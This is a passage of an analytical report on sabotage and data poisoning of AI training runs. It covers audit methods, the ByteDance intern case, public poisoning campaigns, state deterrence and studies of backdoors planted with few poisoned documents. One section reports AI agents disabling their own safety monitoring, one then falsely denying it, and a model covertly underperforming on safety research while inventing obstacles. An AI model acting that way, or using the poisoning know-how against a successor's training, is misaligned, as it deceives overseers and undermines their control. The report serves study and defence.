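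Deterministic, or repeatable, training removes this variation. The software fixes the order of every addition and every exchange between chips, and records random choices, such as the order of the data, so it can repeat them. Healthy hardware then produces identical bits each time. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 per cent and a 70 per cent cut in debugging time. Other developers may find the switch harder, because ByteDance's engineers had to rewrite some basic routines.

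Repeatable training would also let an auditor check a checkpoint's hash afterwards. They could start from a trusted checkpoint, run the approved code on the approved data on separate machines, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. A mismatch would mean that faulty hardware or an unrecorded change had affected the steps in between. This would require a record of every authorised change, which is hard to keep when engineers restart jobs as often as they do at ByteDance. The auditor would also need to reproduce the original set-up closely. Zheng and colleagues found that shrinking the cluster could change the loss more than a faulty chip did.

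Replaying a whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so an auditor would have to check a sample. Suppose the auditor replays a random share *q* of the intervals between checkpoints, and tampering affected *k* intervals. The chance of catching at least one of them is roughly:

**1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

An auditor who replays 1 per cent of the intervals has about a 63 per cent chance of discovering tampering that affected 100 intervals, but only a 1 per cent chance if it affected one. The auditor would do better to start with intervals that already look suspicious, such as those around an unexplained restart.

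The table compares what the different checks can detect.

| Check | Faulty chip | Mistake in the approved code | Unauthorised code change | Checkpoint swapped in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient curves | If the effect is large | If the effect is large | If the effect is large | If the effect is large |
| Repeating a step on the same chip | If the chip fails only sometimes | No | No | No |
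| Repeating a step on other machines | Usually | No | Only if those machines run the approved code | No |
| Comparing a checkpoint's hash before and after storage | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replaying an interval from a trusted checkpoint with approved code and data | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |

Recomputation is good at detecting faulty chips because the second result usually differs from the first, but altered code gives the same wrong result both times. Unless it had a large effect on the loss, poisoned data in an approved dataset would pass all these checks, because each repeat would use the same data.

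### Signs of intent

An alarm alone does not identify the cause. Aegis once reported what looked like a hardware fault, but the cause was training software that had read invalid input and written outside its allocated memory. Investigators also have to examine the pattern of problems and the related records.

If a fault stays with one chip when the job moves elsewhere, the likely cause is hardware. For every incident that Aegis confirmed, Lei and colleagues could reproduce the fault on the chip where it first occurred. If faults appear wherever a particular account has launched jobs or edited code, investigators should examine that account. But its owner may be an honest engineer who maintains a faulty library, or an intruder may be using a stolen password. A fault that stays with one chip may also be sabotage, because researchers have shown that an attacker can deliberately cause hardware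 faults in GPUs, the type of chip on which most large models train.

Damage that is selective rather than random suggests sabotage, but faulty chips can also cause it. One chip at ByteDance produced errors at regular intervals across its output because one of its many execution units was defective. Others failed only in certain operations, or only for numbers within a certain range. Selective damage is stronger evidence of sabotage when it depends on something that has no effect on the chip, such as which team owns a job. In 2024, for example, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with one team's model training. But damage confined to one team may still be accidental, because that team may be the only one using a faulty piece of software.

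Replacing the hardware helps distinguish a bad chip from other causes. A problem that persists on new machines probably lies in the code, the data or the weights, but it may still be an honest mistake. New chips would not have fixed SmolLM3's error, for example. A problem that disappears is also ambiguous. Lei and colleagues describe a faulty chip that passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later, and an attacker may have stopped only temporarily. Matching results from the old and new machines prove little if the same malicious software has reached both. This is a concern with malware like fast16, which corrupted engineering calculations.

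Missing logs are suspicious because intruders delete them to hide what they did, but a crash can also destroy the latest entries, and many organisations routinely discard old logs to save space. Complete logs do not rule out sabotage either, since an insider may need only commands that their job already permits.

No single sign is conclusive, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one unexplained incident in 1,000 is deliberate, and that a certain sign is 20 times as common in deliberate cases as in accidents. Finding that sign raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 29 per cent, and a third to about 89 per cent. But the signs are often connected. A failing storage server, for example, can both damage checkpoints and lose logs, so investigators should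 not count the two as independent evidence.

Because accidents are so common, it makes sense to test for them first. Before testing, engineers should copy the logs, the checkpoint and the exact code in use, because rebooting a machine or reinstalling its software may fix an ordinary fault but can also erase evidence of an attack.

### Is degradation easy to notice?

Banerjee and Aarne expect capability tests to reveal general degradation. That is reasonable for large drops, since anyone would notice if a model scored zero on a reading test.

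Small drops in model performance are harder to detect. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, light corruption raised the final loss by about 0.02. The researchers could see this because they had also trained the same model without faults from the same checkpoint. They had repeated fault-free runs of their two smallest models too, and the final losses differed by less than 0.0005. Without a clean run, a developer whose final loss is 0.90 cannot tell from the loss curve that it should have been 0.88.

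Benchmarks have a similar problem because their scores are noisy. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

**√(p × (1 − p) / n)**

If a model gets 80 per cent right on a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 percentage points, so the score could easily differ from the model's true ability by up to about 2.5 points. Longer tests reduce this error, but harmless choices during training also change the score. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a healthy server with the data in a different order, its accuracy changed by between 1.3 and 2.5 points on the three tests reported in the main paper. A developer could easily attribute a loss of one or two points to chance.

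Developers have partial substitutes for a clean run. They can compare a model with its predecessor at the same stage of training, or use small trial runs to estimate how well a larger model should perform. Comparison allowed SmolLM3's developers to catch and fix a problem, though only after a trillion tokens of training. Estimates from trial runs are less reliable if those runs use the same corrupted code or data, because they will underperform too, and the larger model will then appear to be doing as well as expected.

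## Who might corrupt a training run, and the recorded cases

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker who might sabotage a training run: governments, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, which are AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. They judge governments the most likely to attack, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. By contrast, the best-documented public case involves an intern, and there is no confirmed public case of a government or an AI system corrupting a training run. But the public record includes only attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed, and a company that finds tampering in its own cluster has obvious reasons not to disclose it.

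### Insiders

Insiders already have the access that other attackers would have to steal. Junior researchers and engineers handle training code, data and weights every day, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that their actions attract less attention inside a company than an executive's. Some may be working for a foreign intelligence service, and others may have ideological motives or a personal grievance. The threat of prosecution and lawsuits should deter many of them.

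The ByteDance case apparently grew out of a quarrel within a research team. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at the company, which owns TikTok, had planted malicious code in its training systems. The rumours put the number of GPUs involved at more than 8,000 and the losses at tens of millions of dollars. On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had disrupted model training in its commercial technology team and that it had dismissed him in August (Yicai, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*). It called the rumoured losses exaggerated but gave no figure of its own, and it denied that the intern had affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. One headline put the damage at $10 million, but that number came from the social media posts (Rogelberg 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an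 intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

In an internal memo of 5 November, ByteDance alleged that the intern, surnamed Tian, had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). ByteDance sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* notes that it is unusual in China for a company to sue an intern, and for so much money. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

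Tian Keyu, a master's student at Peking University, denied everything at first. He blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police, according to a company insider quoted in Xu (2024), *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*. ByteDance sued because of these repeated denials, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern*. Soon afterwards NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave an award to an image-generation paper he had written with colleagues at ByteDance and his university.

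Reports differ on how much harm the company admitted. According to Yicai, ByteDance said in October that the incident had no impact on "the project", but in its November memo the company accused Tian of significantly disrupting a research project and wasting a lot of resources. A loose translation probably explains the difference, since Rogelberg and TechNode both report that the company ruled out harm only to its commercial or official projects. ByteDance has consistently described the target as research, and no report suggests that a corrupted model reached customers.

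Tian gave his own version two years later, after investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company. He now admits that he interfered with another intern's programs, but he says that this intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their work, and that the team's manager had done nothing about complaints. Former colleagues then circulated a document that disputes much of this. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) compares the two accounts in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

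| | ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | June and July 2024 | About ten days | About four months |
| What it affected | One research project | One intern's programs, about five times | Two research projects, one of them a strategically important video model |
| Why he did it | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | To stop an intern who was harming others | They dispute that he was retaliating |

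The colleagues' document has some weight because three people signed it, and ifeng found that two of them were joint first authors on the video model paper. But it is still one side's account. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to its new allegations when ifeng published its report, and nobody has publicly released the underlying logs.

If the document is accurate, the team found the cause by luck. From May to July, training of the video model failed intermittently. The engineers reread logs, reran jobs and tried other machines, but could not tell whether the fault lay in the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. On 30 July, someone looking into another failure noticed altered code on one machine. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. The next day, colleagues found more suspicious code in his personal directory. They also say he had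 been attending the meetings where the team tried to diagnose the failures. An insider who joins the investigation can learn what it has ruled out and misdirect it, so a team that suspects sabotage should probably limit who hears about its findings.

Tian rejects the word "poisoning" in an interview described by 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese article that finds many points still in doubt. His objection is reasonable, because the public allegations concern code and running programs, not altered training data. But by his own account, he deliberately stopped or stalled another person's programs, without permission, in order to affect them, which meets the four conditions for training-run sabotage. Asked whether the other intern had done much the same, he said that it was different because that intern had administrator rights and was acting more openly. However, having administrator rights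 does not show that the organisation approved the intern's actions. If the other intern really was stopping colleagues' jobs to take their GPUs, that may also have been sabotage.

The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the company's main claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the payment and the forfeited wages may overlap.

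The admission confirms that an insider interfered with training at a major AI company, but not how long the interference lasted or how much it cost. The case also raises doubts about how far the law deters insiders. Banerjee and Aarne expect severe legal consequences to deter some of them, but they are referring to US espionage and computer-crime law. Tian has faced a civil judgment of about $70,000 and has since raised a large sum from investors. The outcome might be quite different for someone who planted a backdoor in a product or worked for a foreign government.

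Ordinary security measures might have limited the damage. An industry insider told Yicai that ByteDance had not separated permissions well enough. The insider added that live monitoring could catch misuse but is expensive and requires several departments to cooperate. Both measures work best against junior staff. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that chief executives and technology chiefs might be tempted to build in a secret loyalty if their company suddenly pulled far ahead of its rivals. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what can happen when leaders hold power without accountability. Those scandals make the concern reasonable, but no executive is publicly known to have done this to an AI model.

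### Outsiders who use the open web

Outsiders can poison public web pages without any access to an AI company, but they have little control over what its models learn. Banerjee and Aarne compare such attacks to "spray and pray".

Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, tries to do this on a large scale. It supplies website owners with code containing deliberate mistakes, hoping that AI companies' crawlers will collect it and their models will learn from it. Its members "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to a statement on its website quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). The statement cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that such systems threaten humanity. An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that regulation could no longer stop a technology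 that had already spread worldwide.

Since its members say that they want to damage models, Poison Fountain clearly counts as data poisoning, whereas the Pravda Network's aims are uncertain.

There is no public evidence that they have succeeded. To damage a model, the faulty code would have to get into a crawl, survive the developer's filters and make up enough of the training data to matter. An investigator would then have to show that the code made the model worse. Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many site owners would take part or how easily companies could remove the material. Public code is also full of accidental bugs, so developers who train on it already have to cope with them.

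The lack of visible damage is only weak evidence that the campaign has failed. A small effect would be hard to notice, and a company that noticed one would have little reason to announce it. Also, models whose training data predates January 2026 could not have learned from the campaign's material.

By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* had described a growing online movement to feed AI systems misleading or corrupted material, and warned of collateral damage. The movement's growth means more people are trying to poison developers' data, but it doesn't show whether any of them have succeeded.

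*The Register*'s anonymous source said that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. If so, they could have access to private data, filters or training code, which would give them far better opportunities to corrupt a training run than a public website does. But nobody has publicly confirmed who they are, and there is no sign that any of them have used such access for sabotage.

Terrorist organisations might use the open web as well. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to have small budgets and limited technical skills, which would push them towards crude poisoning of public data that developers can detect fairly easily. Ordinary criminals have less reason to try, since ransomware and data theft pay better. The main exception Banerjee and Aarne discuss is someone who biases a model that investors rely on and then trades on its advice. They doubt this would be worth the effort,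 because nobody can predict how far a model's advice will move the market.

#### The DeepSeek claim

The intention behind Poison Fountain is known, but it has had no known effect. In another case, Banerjee and Aarne claim that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories from which the model later learned. The backdoor supposedly let users get past the model's safety restrictions.

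Banerjee and Aarne rely on this case to conclude that attacks on AI integrity are already happening outside the laboratory and that outsiders can plant a simple backdoor by poisoning pretraining data. The only source they cite for it is *Poison in the Pipeline*, which Pliny, who carried out the attack, co-wrote. His account may well be right, but they report no independent test of it.

Confirming the claim would require showing three things. The first is that the text was in the training data, which outsiders cannot check directly because DeepSeek released the model's weights but not the data. The second is that the model learned the text during training, because a chatbot connected to a search engine may instead find the text on a web page and follow it, which would not be an attack on training. The third is that the phrase works better on R1 than on models that never saw the text, because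 users have often talked chatbots out of their restrictions without poisoning anything.

A researcher could partly test the claim by running the published weights offline and comparing the phrase with similar ones that Pliny never posted. If his phrase alone worked, that would be good evidence that R1 had learned it. It would not show that he had planted it in the repositories, because other people might have copied his text elsewhere. The claim is plausible, but the evidence cited for it is too weak to confirm that a commercial model was poisoned.

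### States

Governments have more money and better hackers than other attackers. They can also recruit insiders, so an attack by a government may look like the work of one unhappy employee. Banerjee and Aarne suggest several motives, including military advantage and holding back a rival's AI industry.

States have sabotaged other technology. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton targeted industrial safety and control systems. The malware fast16 corrupted engineering calculations. These cases show that well-resourced attackers can interfere quietly with technical work, but none involved an AI training run.

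Governments also have reasons to hold back. Banerjee and Aarne note that a state caught attacking an American company would risk diplomatic damage and retaliation. It would also have to use up scarce tools, such as software flaws that nobody else knows about, which it might prefer to save for other targets.

They thought it unlikely that anyone would invest heavily in sabotaging models at the capability levels of the time. They saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI, and AI was not yet essential to developing weapons. This is consistent with their view that states are the likeliest attackers, because that ranking compares states with other attackers and covers subversion as well as sabotage. A government might gain little from making a rival's chatbot slightly worse but a great deal from a hidden backdoor in a model the rival's civil service uses. They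 also expected sabotage to become more attractive as AI grew more important to the military, so their judgement could go out of date quickly.

#### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the more ambitious argument that sabotage can be a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

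Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with AI far beyond human ability might be able to dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system instead, the rivals could suffer too. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project before it finishes, and data centres and training runs are fairly easy to disrupt. A government that understands this should expect sabotage if it tries to race ahead, so it has less reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

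In their account, rivals could begin by spying, then turn to covert sabotage, including tampering with weights or training data. If that failed, they might openly attack a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The paper recommends that governments make these stages clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some form of inspection, so that a dispute over one project is less likely to become a war.

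A simple calculation, which leaves out any further retaliation, helps explain what critics object to. Suppose that rivals detect a project in time with probability *d*, and that sabotage then stops it with probability *s*. If winning is worth *V* and the attempt costs *C*, a government interested only in the expected gain will race when:

**(1 − d × s) × V > C**

If *d* is 80 per cent and *s* is 70 per cent, the project has a 44 per cent chance of success. Racing is then worthwhile if the prize is worth more than about 2.3 times the cost, and a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may value the prize far more highly.

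Critics doubt that either probability would be high enough. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025) argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading because AI progress, unlike a missile launch, is gradual and hard to see from outside, and sabotage might only delay a project. David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more sympathetic in *Refining MAIM*, but he thinks the plan needs clearer limits that apply earlier. If rivals wait until AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, they may have too little time to notice and respond.

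Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) reply to such objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or perfectly clear limits, and that critics need to compare it with the realistic alternatives. The first point is fair, because a government may hold back from a gamble even if it has a reasonable chance of winning. But uncertainty can also make leaders reckless, especially if each side fears the other is about to finish.

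Covert sabotage also fits the theory poorly because deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat. If a team blames its disappointing model on bad data or unstable training, the saboteur has delayed the team but has not deterred anyone. A team that does expect sabotage may blame a rival for an accident. Training runs on large clusters can break down every few hours, so a government that treated each unexplained failure as a possible attack would have many chances to make a dangerous mistake.

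The disagreement with Banerjee and Aarne is mostly about timing. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading powers can already threaten each other's AI projects, while Banerjee and Aarne think attacking those projects was not yet worthwhile. Both could be right. The argument for MAIM is about what governments have reason to do, and is not evidence that any of them has sabotaged a training run.

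### AI systems

AI agents increasingly write the code and run the experiments that go into new models, which gives them some of the same access as junior engineers. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of their time probably could not tamper with a successor's training, but that later ones might soon be able to. They also noted that many companies want AI to automate AI research, including alignment research, so models would have ample opportunity to tamper unless developers added safeguards.

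In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do so, and one later falsely denied it, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to complete its task, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

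The false denial is the more troubling part. Clearer permissions may prevent a misunderstanding, but a false account makes it harder for investigators to find out what happened, whatever the reason for the original action. Two incidents without a comparison group give little idea of how often this happens. The agents changed monitoring systems, not the training of another model. Weaker monitoring would make tampering easier to hide, but OpenAI did not report that either agent had taken advantage of it.

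In November, OpenAI published stronger evidence of a different problem. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on the tasks described as safety research and about 16 per cent on the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

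The matched tasks make it unlikely that the safety work was simply harder. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that something in the later training contributed to it, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, sound questionable out of context, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. If the model had refused, the researchers would have known that the work was not done. Instead, they received poor work that looked like an honest attempt, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

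Neither disclosure is a confirmed case of an AI system poisoning its successor. That would require evidence that an agent had changed a later model's training data or code without authorization, and some sign that it meant to affect the result. OpenAI's November finding concerns the quality of research, and a model can do bad research without altering any training run.

The distinction could become hard to maintain, however. Suppose an agent has the job of writing the code that trains the next model to behave safely, and it deliberately writes code that works badly. A human reviewer believes the code is the agent's best effort and approves it, so the change is recorded as authorised. But if authorisation requires that reviewers know what they are approving, this change was not authorised, because the agent hid that the code was deliberately bad. It would then be training-run sabotage, and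 access logs would be of little help in finding it. In its own tests, OpenAI could see the gap only because it had given the model the same kind of work under two descriptions.

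## How much poisoned data it takes

Unlike an insider, an outsider has to hope that enough planted material ends up in the corpus, which is all the text a model trains on. A larger corpus makes the attack harder if the attacker needs to poison a certain share of it, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

Research on pretraining used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which that share was 0.1 per cent. On this assumption large models looked safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is to use about 20 tokens per weight, so ten times the weights means ten times the text. For the K2 flagship's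 15.1 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be about 15 billion tokens, or roughly nine million documents of the average length in the 2025 study, which few outsiders could plant.

There were already reasons for doubt. The 2024 experiments gave models of every size the same amount of text, so they could not show what happens when the corpus grows with the model. Research on fine-tuning had also found that larger models were easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models on average picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, although the Gemma-2 family probably showed the reverse. If larger models learn more from each example, that could offset some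 or all of the dilution of poisoned data in a larger corpus.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption in a joint project by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount of data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

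The poison taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. This behavior does little harm, but it can be measured during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests can't be measured until post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

To detect gibberish, the team measured the perplexity of the text that each model produced:

**perplexity = e^(average loss per token)**

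A perplexity of 20 means the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers compared outputs with and without the trigger on 300 test passages and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table shows how far this departs from the older assumption. Its third column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1 per cent of the corpus, at the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

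| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1 per cent share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035 per cent |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001 per cent |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003 per cent |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016 per cent |

According to a summary by Anthropic, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model, which was trained on the smallest amount of clean text, and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, the effect was similar across all four model sizes.

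These results alone could mean that dilution weakens poison but larger models compensate by learning faster. The extra runs on the smallest model help to separate the two effects, because they kept model size fixed while the dataset grew from 6 billion to 24 billion tokens. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, somewhere between 150 and 250, so extra clean text made little difference, at least over that fourfold range.

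Experiments that used less compute support this. The team took a half-trained public model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training on data in which 0.1 to 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned, meant to make it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Poisoning a late checkpoint of the same model changed its scores on standard benchmarks by no more than one percentage point, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the attack.

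### How far the result extends

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues poisoned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor passed 80 per cent success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the equations the team fitted to its fine-tuning results, the number needed barely rises with the dataset's size, growing roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm, though other equations might fit about as well.

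The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains. On the smallest GPT-3.5 Turbo dataset, the attack needed about 90 at the lowest learning rate and about 20 at the highest, which was 16 times the lowest rate. The figure of 250 documents comes from one behaviour and one training recipe, so a developer can't assume that a smaller number is safe.

Further clean training weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. In Pythia, the German-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. In one of these tests, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester would have had fewer accidental activations to notice. Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost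 to zero. The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which cut the success rate almost to zero in Pythia and below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. That test favoured the defender, because the extra training directly opposed the planted behaviour.

More complicated behaviour may need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an AI agent take a harmful action on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then post-trained each model on clean data. They counted a test as a success if the agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate rose with model size, from 13 to 52 to 93 per cent with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, and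 from 2 to 4 to 10 per cent with the other.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the less effective trigger. At the original share, equivalent to about 500,000 documents, the backdoor had worked on 20 per cent of the test prompts in one run. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, it worked on only 1.4 per cent. The comparison between the studies is rough, because Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured it before, and the low-dose result comes from a single run. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so changing the number of poisoned documents always changed their share too, and we cannot tell from the results which of the two mattered.

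Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples, and it never showed the planted behaviour. When they mixed the same poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples of a similar task, the behaviour appeared in 72 per cent of responses to prompts containing the trigger. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still did not produce the behaviour.

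They suggest this happens because the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training can attach the behaviour to either one. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger the better predictor of the behaviour. About 500 poisoned examples were still necessary in that experiment, and replacing all the clean examples with unrelated ones removed the effect.

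Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned two small language models, and nobody knows whether the same thing happens in pretraining. For fine-tuning, though, the result means that a developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch and sees nothing wrong has not shown that the batch is harmless in the full dataset.

### Where the share still matters

Diluting poisoned data with clean data sometimes makes the poisoning less effective. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research in which poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the human preference data used in reinforcement learning failed to plant a general-purpose backdoor. In their own experiments, the effect of poisoning weakened when training batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

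The share also matters when poison makes a model generally worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion weights on different shares of poisoned text. They compared each with a clean model of the same design and measured how much worse it predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

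**relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ**

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how much dilution helps. If a developer cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth of what it was, the damage also falls to a hundredth when *a* is 1, but only to a tenth when *a* is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss changes smoothly with the poisoned share, the exponent *a* should normally be 2 near the best clean model. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, so they looked for an explanation in a simplified model they could solve exactly. In this model, rare examples carry much of the useful information, and the learner caps the influence of extreme examples. Lowering the cap limits the poison's influence but also throws away useful rare examples. The best cap changes with the poisoned share, which produces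 fractional exponents.

The exponent then depends on how much clean data there is for each thing the model has to learn. Where clean examples are scarce, one poisoned example can outweigh them, so halving the poisoned share halves the number of points affected but leaves the harm at each remaining point unchanged. Where clean examples are plentiful, a little poison reaches every point but the clean examples outweigh it, so lowering the poisoned share reduces the harm everywhere. For one typical setting of the model, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data is scarce and 1 when it is plentiful.

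If real language models behave like this, the total size of a corpus is a poor guide to how well it resists poisoning. A corpus of trillions of tokens may contain only a few reliable documents about an obscure chemical or a small town, and a few false ones could do lasting damage on those topics. But Halder and colleagues have not yet established the assumptions that link their theory to real models, and in their experiments both C and *a* changed with model size and during training. They did not measure whether backdoors worked, so their theory doesn't explain the 250-document result. The two findings are compatible, since a working backdoor barely changes the average loss.

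### From the web to the corpus

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas an outsider's documents would first have to get through crawling and curation. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training data is the main obstacle for attackers, and that knowing how few they need therefore helps them less than it might seem.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would get through. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated an outsider's additions without touching any live website. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

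**chance of inclusion = chance that a page is open to outsiders × chance that text extraction keeps the addition × chance that the page passes curation**

The values were 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 per cent, and multiplying them gives about 0.13 per cent, or one success in roughly 750 attempts. Curation was the stricter of the two processing stages, but it did not remove poisoned pages significantly more often than comparable pages with their original text, which passed 7.2 per cent of the time. The filters targeted low-quality pages and discarded most of the planted text along with them.

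Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. They consider this feasible with automated tools. They also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of a typical corpus, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that level.

Even the lower estimate may be optimistic for the attacker. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the planted texts in the simulation averaged fewer than 40 words. Nobody has shown that 250 texts that short would plant a backdoor. Some websites may also have defences that the researchers could not see in the archived pages. However, the researchers tested only the curation process behind the open Dolma 3 dataset, and a company with looser filters might admit more planted texts.

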